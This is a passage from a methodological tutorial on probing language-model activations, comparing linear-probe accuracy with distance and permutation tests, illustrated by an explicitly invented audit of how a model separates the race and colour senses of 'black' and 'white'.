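For the sense contrast, the encoding probe's features could be the target word, its sense, the template and the sentence length. The probe also needs a feature for each combination of word and sense to predict all four corners of the XOR square. Sense alone does not help predict the activation there, because the two senses have the same mean activation.

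Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an encoding probe's results depend on which features researchers include and how they represent them, and that the results do not show whether the model uses a feature. If two features always occur together, removing either one may change the results little, because the other can replace it. So if each sense came from its own source, an encoding probe could not separate sense from source.

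### Supervised projections and two-dimensional plots

Researchers often use labels to find a direction, project activations onto it, and then plot the result or measure the distance between the classes. If they project the same sentences they used to find the direction, the projection can create the separation. In the pure-noise example, projecting those sentences onto the line through the two class means puts the classes 9.05 apart with a spread of about 1, which a plot would show as two widely separated clusters. With new sentences projected onto the same line, the classes would overlap completely, so researchers should plot only sentences they did not use to find the direction.

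Principal component analysis ignores the labels, so it cannot fit them by chance in the same way. *Transformers learn factored representations* uses it as a check and notes that the predicted shapes remain visible in such plots without fitting a regression to produce them. But a plot of the first two components shows only the two directions of greatest variation, so race and colour could overlap there and still be perfectly separate along the tenth component. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP mainly preserve which points are close neighbours, so the gaps between clusters in their plots do not reliably measure distance.

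Two-dimensional drawings can also misrepresent how points lie in many dimensions. Chou and colleagues note that most points in a high-dimensional bell-shaped cloud lie near the surface of a sphere, although a drawing makes the cloud look densest at its centre. If colour sentences have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, almost all of them lie about 64 from the centre. If race sentences have a standard deviation of 2 around the same point, they lie about 128 from it and surround the colour sentences, as in the ring. The two classes would still overlap heavily in a plot of two ordinary coordinates.

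### Permutation tests that keep templates together

Swapping labels template by template, as in the permutation test for a probe's AUC, can also give a baseline for most of these measures. Any choice of layer or projection must be made again for each shuffle. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b is the number of shuffled results at least as extreme as the real one and m is the number of shuffles. If the same cue appears in several templates, all its sentences must share a label in each shuffle. Otherwise, a consistent difference between "ancestry" and "bicycle" could be mistaken for a general difference between race and colour.

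When each template contains only one sense, researchers need to shuffle the labels among whole templates. Suppose there are ten race templates and ten colour templates, each with 20 sentences. Templates vary with a standard deviation of 1 on each of 4,096 coordinates, sentences from the same template have identical activations, and sense has no effect. The class means will still be about 28.6 apart, because each is an average of only ten templates. Shuffling whole templates also gives a distance of about 28.6, but shuffling individual sentences gives about 6.4, which would make the observed distance wrongly seem significant. Nadaf similarly treats each prompt as one unit, because responses to the same prompt are correlated.

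A small number of templates limits how small the p-value can be, however many sentences the templates contain. Five crossed templates allow 32 combinations of swaps. Swapping all five gives the same distance between class means as swapping none, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six templates. The number of shuffles also sets a minimum, about 0.0001 for 10,000 shuffles. Nadaf describes a p-value at that minimum as the resolution of the test, not an estimate of the true probability.

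Subspace overlap needs two baselines. To test whether race and colour vary along different directions, researchers can pool the differences from both contrasts, split them at random into two sets many times while keeping each template together, and calculate the overlap for each split. A real overlap below almost all of these values is evidence that the directions differ. To test whether the two contrasts share any directions, they can compare the real overlap with that of random subspaces drawn from the data's covariance. For example, the real overlap might be 0.3, with the random splits giving 0.7 to 0.9 and the random subspaces 0.1 to 0.2. Race and colour would then share more structure than unrelated contrasts but still differ in some directions.

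## Finding out why the two measurements disagree

A probe can score near chance while a distance measurement on the same activations shows a difference between two classes. Both results can be correct, because detecting that two classes differ takes far less data than learning to classify individual examples.

### One data set, two correct results

Suppose race and colour activations follow two normal distributions in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means 2 apart. A probe that used the exact direction from one mean to the other would label Φ(2/2) = 84% of sentences correctly. A researcher with 100 sentences of each sense has to estimate that direction from them.

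The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the class means in the training sentences as its weights. If the true means are δ apart, there are d coordinates, and the probe trains on n sentences, its average accuracy on new sentences is about

Φ(δ² / (2√(δ² + 4d/n))).

The 2016 draft of *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* gives an equivalent formula, in which n counts the sentences in each class rather than in both together. The term 4d/n, where n is the total, is the squared distance that noise alone would put between the two class means. With 160 training sentences, this term is 102.4, while δ² is only 4. About 96% of the squared length of the weights is therefore error, and the accuracy is Φ(2/10.3), or 58%.

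That leaves 40 sentences for testing. Accuracy measured on 40 sentences has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the probe's expected score is only one standard error above guessing.

A distance test can use all 200 sentences. As calculated earlier, noise alone gives a squared distance between the class means that averages 81.92, with a standard deviation of 1.81. The true difference adds 4, so the expected result is 4/1.81 = 2.2 standard deviations above the noise average. Noise alone produces a value that high about 1.4% of the time.

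With a false-positive rate of 5%, the distance test detects the difference between the classes in about 70% of samples. At the same false-positive rate, the probe has to label at least 26 of the 40 test sentences correctly to pass, which it does in about 22% of samples. A researcher who runs both tests will therefore often find a significant distance but probe accuracy near chance. The classes do differ, but the probe is almost useless for labelling a new sentence.

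More training data would fix the probe, raising its expected accuracy from 70% with 1,600 sentences to 81% with 16,000. The number of sentences needed to detect a difference grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, but the number needed to train a good probe grows linearly. In this example, 225 sentences give the distance test 80% power, while a probe needs about 3,400 to reach 75% accuracy. With four times as many dimensions, the figures would be about 450 and 13,700.

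These calculations assume that the two clouds have the same shape, that the noise is equal and independent in every coordinate, that the sentences are independent, and that the researcher knows the size of the noise. In real activations the noise is not equal in every coordinate, because they vary mostly in a few dimensions. If the noise filled only 50 dimensions, the probe would reach 81% with the same 160 training sentences, and there would be no disagreement to explain.

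Blaming the sample size requires a rough estimate of how many dimensions the activations vary along. A common estimate is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. If this gives 50, a shortage of sentences is unlikely to explain why a probe fails at a separation of 2.

### How much an accuracy test loses

The 2021 version of *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*, by Kim, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, calculates how many more samples a test needs if it uses a probe's accuracy to judge whether two classes differ. For bell-shaped classes that differ only in their means, an accuracy test needs at least √π (about 1.77) times as many samples as the matching distance test. The researcher in the example would need about 354 sentences instead of 200.

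Two losses account for this. Dividing the sentences into training and test halves multiplies the expected number of standard deviations above chance by 0.71. Scoring each prediction only as right or wrong, which ignores the sentence's distance from the boundary, multiplies it by another 0.80. An equal split is the best choice for balanced classes. In the example, it gives 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 when 160 sentences are used for training.

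The researcher can avoid much of this loss by using five-fold cross-validation and scoring the probe by AUC. Cross-validation uses every sentence for both training and testing, and AUC takes account of each sentence's distance from the boundary. The expected AUC is 0.61, which is 1.9 standard deviations above chance after the correction for cross-validation, not far below the distance test's 2.2.

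Kim and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, in which the difference between the means shrinks as the number of dimensions and samples grows. Even the best possible classifier can then approach 50% accuracy, while a test of the means still has a useful chance of detecting the difference. A better probe would not help in that case, because the classes overlap almost completely.

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, compared the two approaches on small simulated data sets with 40 observations and 23 dimensions. They used shuffled labels to set the threshold for every test. Tests of the difference between means usually detected a shift more often than tests based on the accuracy of linear classifiers. They also state that accuracy tests need at least 6.3 times as many samples, but they derived that figure from the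 2016 draft, and the published version replaces it with 1.77.

One reason they give is that accuracy changes in steps. With 40 test sentences, guessing gets at least 25 right 7.7% of the time and at least 26 right 4.0% of the time. A test with a 5% limit on false positives must therefore require at least 26 correct answers, which makes its actual false-positive rate 4.0%. Breaking ties at random barely helped in the simulations. Training on samples drawn with replacement and testing on the omitted observations helped more, but the tests of means still did better.

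Rosenblatt and colleagues conclude that accuracy tests are "never optimal" for detecting a difference. Their evidence is narrower, because their simulations shifted the class means, which is the kind of difference a test of means is designed to find. They acknowledge that this is one reason the test of means did better.

### Distances and decoding in brain recordings

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier because they also train classifiers on a few dozen recordings with many coordinates. Rosenblatt and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of about 200 people who each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. They tested small regions of 27 measurement points each for a difference between the two kinds of sound. They found a difference in 1,232 regions by comparing means and in 441 by testing a linear classifier's accuracy, with 399 regions found by both methods.

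Both analyses used the same shuffling scheme and the same limit on false discoveries, so the gap probably reflects a difference in statistical power. But nobody knows which regions truly respond differently to voices, so we can't tell from the counts whether all the extra detections were correct. The classifier also found 42 regions that the distance test missed, which is a reason not to treat the distance test as a complete replacement.

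Other studies have examined reliability, meaning how closely a measure agrees with itself when the recording is repeated. Walther and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, found that classification accuracy was less reliable than Euclidean, Mahalanobis and correlation distances. Guggenmos and colleagues (2018) re-examined this result using magnetic recordings of brain activity from two sessions per person. Weighting each correct or incorrect prediction by the classifier's decision value reduced the loss of reliability, which suggests that part of the problem is scoring predictions only as right or wrong, rather than using classifiers as such. Guggenmos and colleagues recommend the cross-validated Euclidean distance as a default.

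Accuracy also stops reflecting differences in separation when it is close to its maximum. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, a classifier identified almost perfectly which finger a person was moving, so its accuracy could not show which fingers had more similar activity. The researchers used cross-validated Mahalanobis distances to measure those differences. Accuracy had the same limitation for the race probes that scored 1.000 in every model, where the measured separations ranged from about 15 to 29.

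### When accuracy loses little

The advantage of distance tests depends on where the difference lies. When Rosenblatt and colleagues placed the difference in a direction with little variance, neither distance tests nor accuracy tests were clearly better. The best tests were those without regularisation, whether they used distances or accuracy. Race and colour could easily differ in such a direction, so researchers should try more than one strength of regularisation for both the distance and the probe.

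Extreme values also narrow the gap. Kim and colleagues show that the constant that determines the accuracy test's power rises from 0.399 for normally distributed data to at most 0.530 for the heavier-tailed distributions they analyse. Any one extreme activation has a limited effect on a count of right and wrong answers, but not on a squared distance. In simulations with still heavier tails, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that tests of means were still more powerful, but by a smaller margin.

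A flexible classifier can be the better test when nobody knows in advance how the classes differ. Kim and colleagues, for example, would use a neural network for photographs of two beetle species. In the XOR square, the class means coincide, so a test of means cannot detect the difference between the classes at any sample size, but a nonlinear classifier can.

The purpose of the test matters too. A doctor diagnosing patients needs to know how often a classifier is right, and so does an auditor asking whether someone could read the sense of "black" from one activation. A distance between groups can't replace that figure. With about 15,500 test sentences, a probe with a true accuracy of 51% would usually be significantly better than chance but still wrong almost half the time. *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy in the Neurosciences* (2014) warns against confusing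 significance with accuracy, because a difference between means can be significant even when accuracy is that low.

### What each explanation predicts

Sample size is only one reason the two measurements might disagree. The table lists seven explanations and what researchers should see if each is the only problem. The first five prediction columns cover the probe's held-out score, and the last shows whether the geometric result should stand out from results with shuffled labels.

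| Explanation | More data | Nonlinear probe | One probe per word | Relabelling by hand | Unseen templates | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few sentences | Rises a long way | No gain, often worse | No gain | No change | Low, as on familiar ones | Geometry stands out |
| Few marked texts | Rises to a low limit | No gain | No gain | Rises once unmarked texts are removed | Low, as on familiar ones | Stands out in a large sample |
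| Label noise | Rises to a low limit | No gain | No gain | Rises | Low, as on familiar ones | Stands out in a large sample |
| Nonlinear coding | Stays near chance | Rises | Rises if the words shift in opposite directions | No change | Low, as on familiar ones | Subspaces or clusters stand out, but class means may not |
| Shift between training and test | Rises only if the new data cover the new kind of text | No reliable gain | No reliable gain | No change | Much lower than on familiar ones | Stands out in the original kind of text |
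| Artefact in the geometry | Stays near chance | No gain | No gain | No change | Low, and the geometry may vanish | Does not stand out |
| Two different contrasts measured | Neither result changes | No gain | No gain | Reveals two different sets of labels | Neither result changes | Stands out, but for the other contrast |

The explanations in the last two rows hold only if the activations don't contain the contrast the probe was trained to find. If they do contain it, another explanation from the table must account for the probe's failure.

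Several rows look alike until the sample is large. With a separation of 2, the AUC of a linear probe would eventually level off at 0.92 if the only problem were too few sentences, at 0.65 if only 30% of the texts were marked, and at 0.67 if 30% of the labels were wrong. The last two would be hard to tell apart from a learning curve, but someone reading the texts carefully could do it, because only the wrong labels can be corrected.

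A shift between training and test data can lower a probe's score without reducing it to chance. Hai and Li resampled their training sentences so that gender labels correlated with the type of context, either a profession or a personal trait, then tested the probe on sentences without this correlation. The AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation in the training data to 0.615 with a strong one. Results for intermediate correlations were erratic, and each came from a single random draw, so the experiment shows that such a shift can lower the score but not how the drop grows with the strength of the correlation. When every sentence named a group, the probe scored so well that the effect disappeared.

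They also suggest an easy way to test for leakage, by comparing a random split with one that keeps contexts together. In their design, the random split raised the AUC by at most 0.011. A much larger gap for race and colour would mean the probe relies on features of familiar templates.

A permutation test that splits up sentences from the same template can easily miss an artefact in the geometry. As Schütt and colleagues explain, correlated errors can give distances a structure that comes from the experiment, and only shuffles that keep templates together account for this.

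Running every check raises the risk of a false positive. Seven independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would produce at least one about 30% of the time. In Hai and Li's simulations without any signal, sets of 24 uncorrected tests produced at least one 83% to 95% of the time. Researchers should decide beforehand which result would support which explanation, then test the best-supported explanation on new sentences.

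### A race-and-colour case from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the predictions calculated from the formula. An auditor has 50 crossed templates, each using "black" and "white" once for race and once for colour. She takes the final word's activation at layer 16 of a model, where each activation has 4,096 coordinates, and rescales the activations so that the noise is roughly equal in every coordinate. A linear probe trained on 40 templates has an AUC of 0.55 on the other ten. Her race and colour subspaces overlap by only 0.03, so she suspects that the model separates the two senses in a way that a linear probe cannot detect.

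She first checks whether both results concern the same contrast, because this requires no new data, and finds that they do not. She built the group subspace from pairs such as "a Black man" and "a white man", and the hue subspace from pairs such as "a black chair" and "a white chair". The low overlap is between the group and hue contrasts, while the probe tested the sense contrast.

She therefore measures the distance between the race and colour means on the probe's own 200 sentences. The squared distance is 86.0. When she swaps the labels within randomly chosen templates, the squared distance averages 82.0, and 1.4% of the shuffles reach 86.0. The excess of 4.0 suggests a separation of about 2, although values from about 0.5 to 2.8 are also plausible.

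The two measurements now disagree about a single contrast, but only weakly. With a separation of 2 and 160 training sentences, a probe should have an average AUC of 0.61. Chance variation on 40 test sentences moves an AUC by about 0.09 either way, so 0.55 is unsurprising. An AUC of 0.55 would be equally unsurprising if the activations contained no information about the sense and the measured distance were a false alarm, which happens 1.4% of the time.

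Two readers then label all 200 sentences without seeing the original labels. They disagree on six, which implies an error rate of about 1.5% per reader, and the labels they agree on match the templates. Every sentence also has a clear cue, so neither wrong labels nor missing cues can explain the low score.

Nonlinear coding is still possible, but 200 sentences are too few to test for it. The auditor writes 1,000 new templates with new cue words, which give 3,200 sentences for training and 800 for testing. Before running any probes, she calculates the results expected under two explanations. "Black" and "white" shift either in the same direction with a separation of 2, or by the same amount in opposite directions, as in the XOR square.

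| Test | AUC if the shifts match | AUC if the shifts are opposite | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe for both words | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| A separate linear probe for each word | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Trained on "black", tested on "white" | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| A small neural network for both words | No better than the linear probe | Above 0.50 with enough data | 0.77 |

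Both explanations predict the same score for the separate probes, so those scores alone cannot distinguish between them. The probe trained on "black" and tested on "white" has an AUC of 0.73, which rules out opposite shifts. The joint probe's AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a separation of about 1.8, close to the first estimate. When the auditor shuffles the labels by template and retrains the probe, 95% of the AUCs lie between 0.46 and 0.54.

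She concludes that the activations contain a linear signal for the sense of both words, and that the original probe had too little training data to find it. With unlimited data, the best linear probe would reach an AUC of about 0.90. The low overlap between the subspaces is a separate finding about people and objects, and it still needs its own baselines.

If the joint probe had scored 0.51 on the new sentences, a separation near 2 would have been very unlikely, and the first distance would probably have been a false positive or specific to the original 50 templates. If it had scored 0.80 on new sentences with old cue words but 0.52 on new sentences with new cue words, the probe would have learned the cues instead of the sense.

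### What an intervention adds

An intervention can show whether the model uses the difference that the probe found. It can also help while the probe is still failing, because patching a whole activation does not require finding a boundary between the senses and works even if the model encodes them nonlinearly.

In the invented case, the auditor next asks the model after each sentence whether the last word names a race or a colour. After the colour sentences, the model gives "race" an average probability of 0.05. When she replaces the layer-16 activation of "black" with the one from the matching race sentence, the probability rises to 0.40. Adding only the average difference between race and colour activations instead raises it to 0.25, while adding a random vector of the same length leaves it at 0.05.

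The average difference therefore affects the answer at its natural size, without the large multipliers used in the mortgage experiments. The full swap has a larger effect, possibly because it transfers more information about the sense, but it also transfers traces of the cue word. Swapping activations between two colour sentences with different cues would show whether these traces affect the answer on their own.

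If the shifts for "black" and "white" had been in opposite directions, their average would have been close to zero, and adding it would have had almost no effect. A direction learned from "black" alone would have pushed "black" towards race and "white" towards colour. Swapping whole activations would still have worked for both words.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. When the model answers the question, it can still draw on the word "bicycle" earlier in the sentence, so changing the activation of "black" may have little effect even if the model normally uses that activation. The auditor could change the activation of "bicycle" as well, or repeat the test at other layers. Even if the intervention succeeds, a model that uses the sense of "black" to answer a question about words may not treat people differently. Similarly, Hai and Li point out that a probe's success is evidence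 about a model's representations, not about harm to the people the model affects.

### What to report

A reader can judge a disagreement between a probe and a geometric measure if the report includes:

- the contrast, model, layer, token and labels behind each measurement, and whether both used the same sentences
- the number of templates as well as sentences, the marked share and the estimated rate of wrong labels
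- the probe's held-out score with its range, and the score expected from the measured separation and the amount of training data
- the geometric result next to its values for shuffled labels, with the rule used for shuffling
- every check the researchers ran, including those that found nothing, and which of them they planned in advance
- the size, controls and results of any intervention, or a statement that nobody has tested whether the model uses the information.
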